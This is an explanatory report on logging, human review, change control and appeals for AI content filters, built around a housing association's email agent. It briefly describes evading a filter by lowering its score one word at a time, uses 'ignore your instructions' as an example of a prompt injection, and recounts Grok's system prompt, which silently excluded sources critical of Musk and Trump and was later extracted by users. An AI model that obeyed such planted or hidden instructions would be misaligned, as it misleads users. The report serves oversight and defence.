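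Providers have a good reason to withhold scores, because an attacker who could see them might change a message one word at a time and keep every change that lowered the score. But a provider can leave scores out of ordinary responses and still store them. A contract could require it to keep the score, threshold and filter version under the request number for an agreed period, and to disclose them to a named reviewer who is investigating a particular mistake. Until the provider discloses the score, the operator's log entry should state that the provider holds it, so that nobody mistakes the missing score for a logging fault.

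### Keeping content without keeping too much

Filters pick out threats, medical details and other sensitive material, so a log with full copies gathers the most private emails in one place. The law may forbid keeping some of it. In many countries, possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime, so the log must not copy a suspected image automatically, and staff should ask the police what to do before anyone opens or moves it. The association may also have promised to delete a tenant's data on request, and a forgotten copy in the log would break that promise.

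An operator can protect the content in several ways, and each leaves a later reviewer able to do different things.

| Method | What a later reviewer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Read the email, restore it and run the filter on it again | Everyone with access to the log can read it |
| Encrypted copy, limited access | The same, once a key holder has unlocked it | A key holder can misuse it, and a lost key makes it unreadable |
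| Hash only | Check whether a copy from someone else matches | The reviewer can't read or restore the email |
| Full copy, short retention | Everything until the deletion date, then nothing with the text | A late complaint arrives after the evidence has gone |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one letter gives a different one. If the tenant still has the email in the sent folder, the association can use the hash to confirm that this is the text the filter removed, but it can't recover a deleted email from the hash. Forwarding an email often adds lines to it, so the association should calculate the hash from the original body text and ask the tenant to copy only that part.

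A plain hash also gives little protection to very short texts. Someone who suspected that a message contained only a telephone number could hash every possible number and look for a match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Encrypted copies are the best choice for most of the association's emails. If each email has its own key, deleting the key makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. This lets the association keep its promise to a tenant without searching through months of backup files.

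The retention period has to fit the review schedule. If the association kept copies for 30 days and reviewed March's removals on 10 April, it would already have lost the copies from the first ten days of March. Keeping encrypted copies for 90 days would leave time for the review and for most complaints. The association could keep a copy longer while a complaint is open, and keep the other fields and the hash for a year. If it has to delete a copy early, the entry should include the date and the reason, because a reviewer might otherwise suspect someone of hiding a mistake.

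### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Act would not normally apply to a housing association in Britain. A similar association's AI agent in Dublin would probably not be high-risk if it only booked repairs, but it might be if it helped decide who received social housing.

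The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor its use. The removal of an urgent message could well be an event that must be recorded, but the article does not mention filters or, for most systems, specify which fields a log must contain.

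The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Even this list doesn't include a score or a software version, so an operator could record everything on it and still be unable to explain a false match.

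Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. Other laws can change this period, and both articles specifically mention data-protection law. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The minimum applies to the automatic logs and doesn't by itself require a full copy of every email.

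The Act also counts as a provider any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so an operator that builds its own agent may have both sets of duties. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. An operator therefore doesn't break Article 26 by lacking a score that the model provider never sent, and a filtering decision could remain impossible to explain even if everyone complied.

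None of these three articles applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* give the new dates:

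- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I

Guidance that still gives August 2026 as the start of these duties is outdated, but its practical advice may still be sound. For example, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that deployers tend to lack. A retention policy doesn't prove that a log from five months ago still exists, so a deployer should try to open one.

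### Technical standards for logs

Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems of all kinds, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the first had reached its final draft and the second was out for comment.

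Neither yet gives a company legal certainty under the Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. By October 2026, European Parliament Research had counted one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

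The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists five typical parts of a log entry: the time, the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a level of severity. It also calls for links between related entries where they are technically feasible and needed to manage risk, and it includes "user redress" as one possible purpose of a log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that entries on errors should cover retries, fallbacks and whether the user received a notification. But it treats these as parts of error handling. A filter that removes the tenant's email as designed produces no error, so a team that followed the list literally might record nothing.

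Some of the gaps may be unavoidable in a standard that covers every kind of AI system. According to the international draft, developers can't fully know what to log until a system is running, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, has a section on continually reassessing which events to log. The association can use the drafts for structure and take the threshold, the version and the later review from its own table.

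### How logs fail

Programmers often log blocks but forget to log rewrites and demotions. A block stops the program, so someone has to write code to handle it, while a rewritten or demoted item moves on to the next step. The log needs to include the text before and after a rewrite, and both the original and new positions of a demoted item, because a low position alone doesn't show that a filter was involved.

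Other logs contain everything but are too hard to search. A tenant who calls the association knows their name and roughly when they wrote, but not the trace identifier. If staff can search only by trace, or have to open thousands of text files, they will probably tell the tenant that there is no record. Inspect is a better model because its list of test results shows how many fallbacks each test had, and users can filter the list to see only the tests that had them. The association's staff should be able to search as easily by sender, date, filter and action.

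Overwritten filter versions are harder to repair. If a developer edits a word list without saving the old one, or the log gives the version only as "latest", nobody can repeat in June a decision the filter made in March. The association can save every version of its own filter, but not the provider's. It can, however, send the provider's filter the same harmless test messages every day and save the results, which would show the day the filter changed. A filter on Azure appeared to change in this way in January 2026.

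### Reconstructing ten decisions

The association can check for these faults by asking someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor, to explain ten filtering decisions using only the log. Five should be marked test messages whose outcomes staff already know, including a rewrite, a demotion and a switch of model, because a sample drawn only from the log would miss any decision that was never recorded. The other five are real decisions chosen at random from the log.

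For each decision, the auditor receives only the sender and the date, which is about what an affected person could supply. The auditor then writes down:

- what the filter removed or changed
- which rule and version it applied, and how far the score was from the threshold
- what the pipeline did next, and which model answered
- who received a notice
- whether anyone has reviewed the decision, and with what result

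The auditor may not question the team or the agent, and even a correct guess counts as a failure. Staff then compare the auditor's answers on the five test messages with what they know happened. For the association's own filters, staff also run the stored content through the stored version of the filter to see whether it produces the recorded score.

In a hypothetical result, the auditor explains seven of the ten decisions. For the other three, the log lacks the original text of a rewrite, has no entry for a demotion, and gives the version used for a removal only as "latest". The team fixes all three faults and repeats the test with ten new decisions, because it could pass a retest on the old ones by repairing only those entries.

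Ten decisions are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If one entry in five were unusable, ten entries chosen at random would all look fine about 11 percent of the time. If one in 50 were unusable, this would happen about 82 percent of the time. The association should therefore repeat the test every few months and after any major change to the pipeline, and add decisions of whatever kind failed last time.

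## Supervising the filters

A log is useful only if somebody reads it and has the power to change what the filter does. People often call this human oversight, a phrase that covers several different jobs.

### What people can oversee, and what it costs

People can approve a filter's rules and thresholds, read individual decisions before or after they take effect, watch the totals for sudden changes, or bring in an outside auditor.

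| Form of oversight | What it catches | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving rules and thresholds | A rule that is wrong for everyone, such as removing every email that quotes a threat | A test and a discussion for each change | Mistakes in applying a sensible rule |
| Reading decisions before they take effect | Individual mistakes, in time to prevent harm | Staff time, and a delay for every held item | Attacks the filter let through |
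| Reading decisions afterwards | Individual mistakes and patterns among them | Less staff time, if a sample is enough | The chance to prevent the harm |
| Watching totals | Broken filters, changed settings and waves of attacks | Very little once the software exists | Steady errors, since 100 mistakes every month look normal |
| Outside audit | Mistakes that staff share or would rather not find | A fee, and a stranger's access to private emails | Whatever goes wrong between audits |

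Reading each decision before it takes effect is the strongest and slowest form of control, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to read. The housing association has few enough filtered emails to review them all this way. Its filter drops 119 in a month, and if an officer spends three minutes on each, including a minute to write down a reason, the work takes about six hours.

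A large platform can't have people read everything it removes. Meta's published figures imply roughly half a billion removals in the third quarter of 2025. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 25 million hours, or about 50,000 people working full time for the quarter. Platforms therefore read only a sample, some of it chosen by priority.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates one such system for Twitter. Software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they attract in their first ten minutes, and moderators start at the top. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. An operator checking for wrongful removals could instead rank items by how much damage a mistake would do, so that staff read possible reports of violence first.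 The operator would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate, because the top-ranked items are not typical.

Outside audits are useful partly because an organisation may not publish its worst figures. EFF cites internal documents, leaked by former Meta employee Frances Haugen, showing that the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". EFF recommends regular audits of outside suppliers and regular audits for bias, with particular attention to less-resourced languages and conflict zones. An auditor who can only send test messages may miss too much, a limitation that *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also raises. The association's auditor should be able to read the rules, the thresholds and the held emails.

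### Whose decisions people accept

Researchers say decision-makers have perceived legitimacy when people accept their right to decide. This differs from accuracy, since people can accept a wrong decision or reject a correct one.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 US Facebook users four moderation decisions each, mostly about posts that had divided opinion in an earlier survey. The researchers randomly chose whether each post stayed up and whether the decision was attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions on topics such as trust and fairness, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale with a range of 20 points.

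Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to do best. The experts' lead over contractors was too small to rule out chance. When participants compared all four, 51 percent called the algorithm the most impartial, but more participants called it the least trustworthy (34 percent) than the most trustworthy (30 percent).

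Agreement with the outcome mattered much more than the process. Scores differed by about 7.4 points between participants who most disagreed with a decision and those who most agreed, which is four times the largest gap between two processes. Agreement alone explained 27 percent of the variation in scores. The participants were bystanders, so "favourable" means a decision they agreed with, not one that benefited them.

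The outcomes were random, so no process was more accurate than any other, and the experts' advantage came entirely from a short description. An organisation could therefore win acceptance by calling its moderators an expert panel without improving their decisions.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of panels that decide whether online content is harmfully misleading. They removed the effect of agreement by asking participants to suppose that they disagreed with each decision. Specialists in the subject averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale. An algorithm scored 1.2 points lower, only slightly above a coin flip, and the head of the social media company scored about the same as the coin flip.

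Juries of ordinary people scored between the experts and the algorithm. Large juries whose members had passed a knowledge test and discussed each case scored about as high as experts. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above a basic jury. Process clearly matters to people who imagine a decision going against them, though the survey may exaggerate how much, because respondents saw little except descriptions of the process.

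Comparisons of human and AI moderators also give no simple ranking. A Penn State experiment varied whether an AI system, a human or both had classified a post. Participants' trust depended on whether the AI made them think of accuracy and objectivity or of an inability to judge nuance.

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how an AI system, professional moderators and 863 users judged ten real comments from AOL's news pages. All ten were of a kind that moderators might remove, such as personal attacks and hate speech. The AI system and the professionals disagreed about four of them. The users, who did not know what either had decided, matched the AI system in 65 percent of their decisions and the professionals in 54 percent.

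This doesn't make the AI system more accurate. Users and the AI system were both more lenient than the professionals, and many users considered a comment toxic but not bad enough to remove. There were only ten comments, so a different selection could also have reversed the result.

The housing association should put accuracy first. A tenant who gets help with a violent neighbour is unlikely to ask who read the email. If the association confirms that it will not act on a message, how it reached that decision matters more, and the tenant is more likely to accept it from a qualified person than from software.

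### When reviewers defer to the machine

A human reviewer can correct a filter only by disagreeing with it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, can make this less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect.

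The association could easily create the same problem. If an officer can confirm a removal with one click but must fill in a form to release an email, the officer has an incentive to agree with the filter. Both choices should take the same effort and require a reason.

Reviewers who disagree with an AI system more often do not necessarily review it better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany hiring or lending decisions to make with advice from an AI system. Participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases whether the system was fair or biased, so their frequent rejections did not single out the biased system. EU Policy Lab (2025), reporting on the same research, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

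Suppose two housing officers each release 50 of the 119 held emails. One chooses at random and releases about 42 legitimate emails and eight attacks. The other reads the emails carefully and releases 50 legitimate ones. Both have overruled the filter on 42 percent of the held emails, so a supervisor has to check which emails they released as well as how many.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. The paper recommends that reviewers make their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that someone audit a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the machine. The association can hide the filter's score and reason until the officer has entered a verdict. It can also mix in a few emails that passed the filter, as it does when it measures errors.

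Adding an AI reviewer doesn't remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change the verdict of an AI judge, even when the judge can inspect the evidence. An operator that uses a second model should give it the email without the first filter's verdict.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in real work. An officer who knows the tenants may defer less than a stranger checking emissions tables, but an officer with a hundred other emails to answer may defer more.

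### How review becomes a formality

Reviewers defer more readily when their working conditions leave them no real alternative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, pairs each condition for effective review with a measurement. Its conditions suggest the following checks for the association:

- Time: the officer needs about three minutes per email. If the rota allows one hour for all 119, that leaves 30 seconds each.
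- Information: the officer needs the whole email, the tenant's earlier messages and, after giving a first verdict, the rule that the filter applied.
- Competence: the officer must be able to recognise an attack without the filter's help, and should practise on cases where the filter is known to be wrong.
- Alertness: the association adds emails with known answers to the folder and counts how many the officer judges correctly.
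- Authority: the officer must be able to release an email without a manager's permission, and someone on duty must be able to stop the filter. A timed drill shows whether they can.

Performance targets can undermine an officer's authority to release emails that the filter has removed. If managers count emails reviewed per hour, an officer who confirms every removal looks more efficient than one who investigates the doubtful ones. Managers should count only emails for which the officer has recorded a reason, and should never penalise an officer for releasing an email in good faith.

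*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a person who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. How soon a supervisor can conclude this depends on the filter's error rate. If 99 percent of a filter's removals were right, the chance of no mistakes among a month's 119 removals would be about 30 percent, but the chance of none in a year would be less than one in a million. The association's present filter has a precision of 16 percent, so a single month without a release would be enough.

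Poor conditions also lead to the wrong person being blamed. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns organisations not to use a human reviewer to deflect responsibility. It cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. If an officer with 30 seconds per email misses the tenant's report of threats, the manager who set the rota is more responsible than the officer.

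### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets the AI Act's requirements for human oversight. It covers only high-risk systems and, like the Act's logging rules, does not apply before December 2027. It probably would not cover the association's agent, but the requirements are a useful minimum.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

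- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

The measures must be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system acts. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

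Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but making reviewers aware of the bias is a weak remedy. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the effort of making a correction affected how many errors people accepted, and a warning doesn't reduce that effort. The article also doesn't set a minimum review time or require testing whether reviewers catch mistakes, so an organisation could train its staff and install a stop button but still give reviewers 30 seconds per email.

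### The instruction in Grok's prompt

Officers could review every held email carefully and still enforce a bad rule. Somebody therefore has to control who can change the rules, as a case from February 2025 shows.

VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This one told Grok 3 to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction silently filtered search results, so someone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation could receive an answer that looked complete without learning that it left out relevant sources.

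Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. The employee had previously worked at OpenAI and, according to Babuschkin, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

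Babuschkin also argued that the system had worked as it should because xAI keeps its prompts open. Openness did help users find the rule within days, after nobody inside the company had stopped it. But the prompt also barred Grok from showing its instructions, which Babuschkin said was only meant to keep them from appearing in answers by accident (The Decoder, 2025). Users still had to extract the text from the chatbot and persuade others that it was genuine.

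Culture was a poor explanation, because a well-run system doesn't let one employee's misjudgement reach every user. Removing the line didn't fix that weakness. In May 2025, another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in conversations about other subjects, and xAI then announced that it would publish the prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

By July, users were arguing about another change, which told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. In *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes the accusations of political bias that followed. Publishing a rule lets people dispute it but doesn't settle whether it is a good rule.

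### Change control

Change control is a procedure for deciding who may alter a system and how. For a filter's rules, it needs at least four parts.

Every rule needs a named owner who can explain why it exists and answer for its mistakes. At the association, the head of housing could own the rule on violent content, and the security manager the rule on prompt injections. The owner should be one person rather than "the IT team", because everyone in a team can assume that someone else is responsible.

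A second person must approve each change. Of the measures here, this is the most likely to have stopped the instruction in Grok. The approver should not report to the person who wants the change, and should see what the change would do. Suppose that after an attack containing the words "ignore your instructions", a staff member proposes holding every email that contains "ignore". A trial run on last month's emails finds 260 legitimate matches, many from tenants who feel the association is ignoring them. The approver can then ask for a narrower rule.

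The software should refuse to load a rule that a second person has not approved. In an emergency, one person could add a rule alone, but it would lapse after 24 hours without that approval. A daily comparison of the running rules with the approved ones would reveal any change that bypassed the procedure.

Outsiders also need a way to check the text of the rules. The association can publish its general rule of holding emails with suspected hidden instructions, but show the exact patterns only to its auditor, since attackers could use them to evade the filter. A rule that protects the organisation's leaders from criticism, like the one in Grok, has no comparable security reason for secrecy.

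Finally, each rule needs an expiry date. This would have made little difference to the short-lived instruction in Grok, but it limits the damage from a bad rule that nobody notices. A rule that discards exact copies of a confirmed attack could expire after 30 days, and the filter would then hold any new copies for an officer. For permanent protection against prompt injections, the date should trigger a review instead of switching the filter off.

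The association can't apply this procedure to its model provider's filters, but it can ask for a contract term that requires notice when those filters change. It can also name someone to read the notices, and it can rerun its marked test emails whenever a notice arrives.

### Signs that nobody is supervising

Some faults in supervision are visible without statistics. Staff give different answers when asked who is responsible for a rule, or name someone who has left. The held-mail folder still contains messages from last month. Reviewers take a few seconds per email and always agree with the filter. Removals doubled in March, and nobody can say whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Managers cite the absence of complaints as proof that the filter works.

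Sending every report only to the team that built the filter is also a bad sign, because that team has a reason to believe it works. The association should send the monthly figures to the head of housing as well. The table shows an invented month in which the association holds suspicious emails for an officer.

| Figure | This month | What should prompt questions |
|---|---|---|
| Emails received and held | 20,000 and 119 | A sharp rise or fall, or 12 or more held in a day |
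| Held emails read and released | 119 and 100 | Unread emails, or no releases |
| Longest wait for an officer | 26 hours | Any wait beyond the end of the next working day |
| Median reading time | 2 min 50 s | Less than a minute |
| Test emails judged correctly by officers | 18 of 20 | Any attack released, or a falling score |
| Test attacks caught by the filter | 19 of 20 | Any fall since last month |
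| Legitimate emails wrongly held, by language | English 0.4%, others 2.4% | A lasting gap between groups |
| Provider refusals, and those a second model answered | 14 and 12 | A growing gap |
| Rule changes, and those with two approvals | 2 and 2 | Any difference |
| Rules past their review date | 1 | Any |

The figures are more useful together. If the number of held emails fell from 119 to 60, the filter might have improved, attackers might have lost interest, or part of the filter might have stopped working. If the filter still caught 19 of 20 test attacks and wrongly held fewer legitimate emails, improvement would be the most likely explanation. If it caught only nine of the 20, someone should look for a fault that day.

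The officers did their job this month, but the filter isn't precise enough. The officers released 100 of the 119 emails, and people who wrote in languages other than English were six times as likely to have a legitimate email held. The head of housing should ask the rule's owner to test a narrower rule, starting with emails in those languages, and to report the result the following month. The two refused requests that no second model answered also need attention, because each may have left a tenant's email out of a summary.

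## Providing appeals and remedies

Officers who read held emails will find many of the filter's mistakes. The people affected can find others, but only if they have somewhere to complain and the complaint leads to a remedy. Most of the evidence on how complaints and remedies work comes from the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to let users contest moderation decisions.

### Appeals to platforms in the EU

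In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million.

The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the figures from the standardised reports that very large platforms filed for those six months. The platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, or 39.1 percent.

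This figure holds up under some simple checks. The nine services whose outcomes Maynard lists separately give 39 percent on their own. Maynard also counts partial reversals, but these hardly affect the result for social media. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports of the eight largest social media platforms and found partial reversals only at Pinterest, at 0.5 percent.

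Google Search is a larger source of uncertainty because it reported 17.8 million complaints without outcomes. Depending on how those ended, the rate for all 63 million complaints could be from 28 to 56 percent. Trujillo and colleagues also found errors or gaps in the data of all eight platforms. For example, TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules, but only 169 million appeared in the public database that should contain the same actions.

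The average also hides large differences. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent of contested decisions, TikTok 46.2 percent and YouTube 9.6 percent.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate covers only the decisions that somebody contested. TikTok reversed nearly half of those, but in the same report it put the precision of its automated moderation at 97.6 percent. The two figures are compatible because the roughly 7.1 million successful complaints equal only 2.8 percent of the 259 million actions in TikTok's report, or 4.2 percent of the 169 million in the database. Some of the complaints may also concern other kinds of decisions.

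People who appeal a moderation decision usually believe it was wrong and care enough to contest it, according to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association. Mistakes are therefore more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions. Making appeals easier can reduce the share of appealed decisions that are mistaken, because more people will then appeal with a weak case.

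A reversal does not always mean the original decision was wrong. Reviewers generally apply the current rules, even if the platform has changed them since the decision. A website owner can remove spam and then ask a search engine to lift a ban that was correct at the time. SHEIN's reversal rate might be high partly because sellers correct their product listings before they appeal. YouTube's low rate could mean that it removes content accurately, that it receives many unfounded complaints, or that its reviewers are reluctant to overrule earlier decisions.

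Reversals can be a misleading measure of a silent filter's accuracy. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for the last quarter of 2023 defined the error rate of its automated moderation as the share of decisions it had overturned, and put it at 1.4 percent. Under this definition, a mistake that nobody contests counts as a correct decision, so the housing association could achieve an error rate of zero by never telling anyone about its filter.

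### Appeals Centre Europe

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. A grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board helped establish one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The centre covers six platforms and is free for users. It asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

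Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 covers more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within the centre's remit. The centre made 10,285 decisions. It could review the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them (59 percent). The other 7,378 decisions (72 percent of the total) were default decisions, in which the user won without anyone examining whether the platform had been right.

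| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

Most of the reviewed cases were complaints about content that a platform had left up, so the 59 percent mainly measures harmful content that platforms missed. The 52 percent in the second row is more relevant to wrongful removals, but it covers only the minority of removals for which the platform sent the content, and those cases may differ from the rest.

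In Maynard's analysis, platforms lost 85.5 percent of the disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025. Default decisions probably also explain this high rate. Platforms lost a similar share of Appeals Centre Europe's cases, 88 percent, if its default decisions count as losses. The high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users had stronger cases at this stage.

Winning a dispute often changes little, because platforms don't have to follow the centre's decisions. The centre receives no consistent data on whether they do. Three civil-society organisations obtained more than 1,000 decisions about hate speech that platforms had left up, and the centre knows of only a few cases in which a platform complied. A platform that sends the centre nothing formally loses the dispute, but can leave the content or account as it was.

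The association needs to keep the disputed email, because a reviewer can't establish what happened without it. The 90-day retention period is long enough only if filing an appeal automatically stops the deletion. Otherwise, if a tenant complained on day 40 and the review took 65 days, the centre's average, the email would be deleted before the review ended.

An average of 65 days is also far too long a wait for someone with a violent neighbour. The association has to decide urgent appeals within hours, and it can act on the reported danger before it knows whether the filter made a mistake.

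Finally, the decision must have a practical effect, which most default decisions lack. If the association can't find the email, it should ask the tenant to resend it or describe it by phone, and an officer should deal with it as if it had arrived normally.

### Do appeals make a system seem fairer?

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made automated moderation seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave participants a greater sense of control. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision and also to the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system.

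The scenarios were hypothetical, and nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that a chance to object is not enough to make people feel fairly treated, but it didn't test how they feel when an appeal succeeds. In the study by Pan and colleagues, agreement with the outcome mattered far more than the process, which suggests that a successful appeal would make a difference.

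In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held workshops to ask affected users what they want from an appeal. The proposals concerned representation, communication and compassion. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* reports interviews with people who had lost Instagram or TikTok accounts and found the appeals opaque and unjust. Transgender users and sex workers faced particular difficulties.

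In a preliminary finding, the European Commission objected that Meta's appeals system did not let users explain their disagreement or submit evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law.

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested appeals that could succeed, in a field experiment with the moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million members. Over four months, 880 banned users appealed. A random half followed the normal procedure, in which the moderators see every message. The others first had to state on a form which rule they had broken, why, and how they would behave in future. The form took a median of just under five minutes to complete.

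Only 131 of the 442 people in the form group completed the form, so moderators had 70 percent fewer appeals to read from that group. They granted 42 appeals in the form group and 48 in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. They replied to 80 percent of the appeals they saw from the form group and 60 percent of those from the other group. People who had written abusive messages were much less likely to finish the form.

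This is good evidence that a short form saves work, but weaker evidence that it does no harm. In samples of this size, a difference of 42 to 48 is consistent with the form having prevented none of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded, or up to about half of them. Atreja and colleagues also warn that the form may have been harder for people whose first language is not English. They did not ask users whether the procedure seemed fair.

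People also need to understand the original decision to use an appeal form well. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they did not know the reason for their ban, although the ban notice had stated it. An appeal form should therefore repeat the date and reason from the notice.

### Legal rights to complain and contest

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to offer a free internal complaint system. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software. Users have at least six months to complain from the day the platform informs them of its decision. If a platform hides a post without sending an Article 17 notice, this period never starts, but that is little help to a user who doesn't know the post is hidden. Article 21 lets users take disputes to independent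 bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Such decisions are allowed in some circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent. The person can then usually contest the result, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

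Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't require it to change the outcome. The right has little to apply to until December 2027, because it depends on the Act's definition of high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed until then.

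| Right | For a dropped email | For a blocked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | No, because the association is not running an online platform | Usually no, though they might cover content that a user publishes through an assistant |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, if the loss seriously affects the sender | Rarely, since most blocks have minor effects; an account ban is a stronger case |
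| AI Act, Article 86 | Only if the filter contributed to a decision covered by the article, such as one on access to public housing support | Only in the same circumstances |

The GDPR is the most promising of these options for a tenant. The Ghent court used data-protection law against Meta's automated restrictions, but a politician's loss of visibility is easier to prove than the loss of one email. It is unclear whether a court would treat a missing repair request as significant, but an unanswered report of violence would be a much stronger case.

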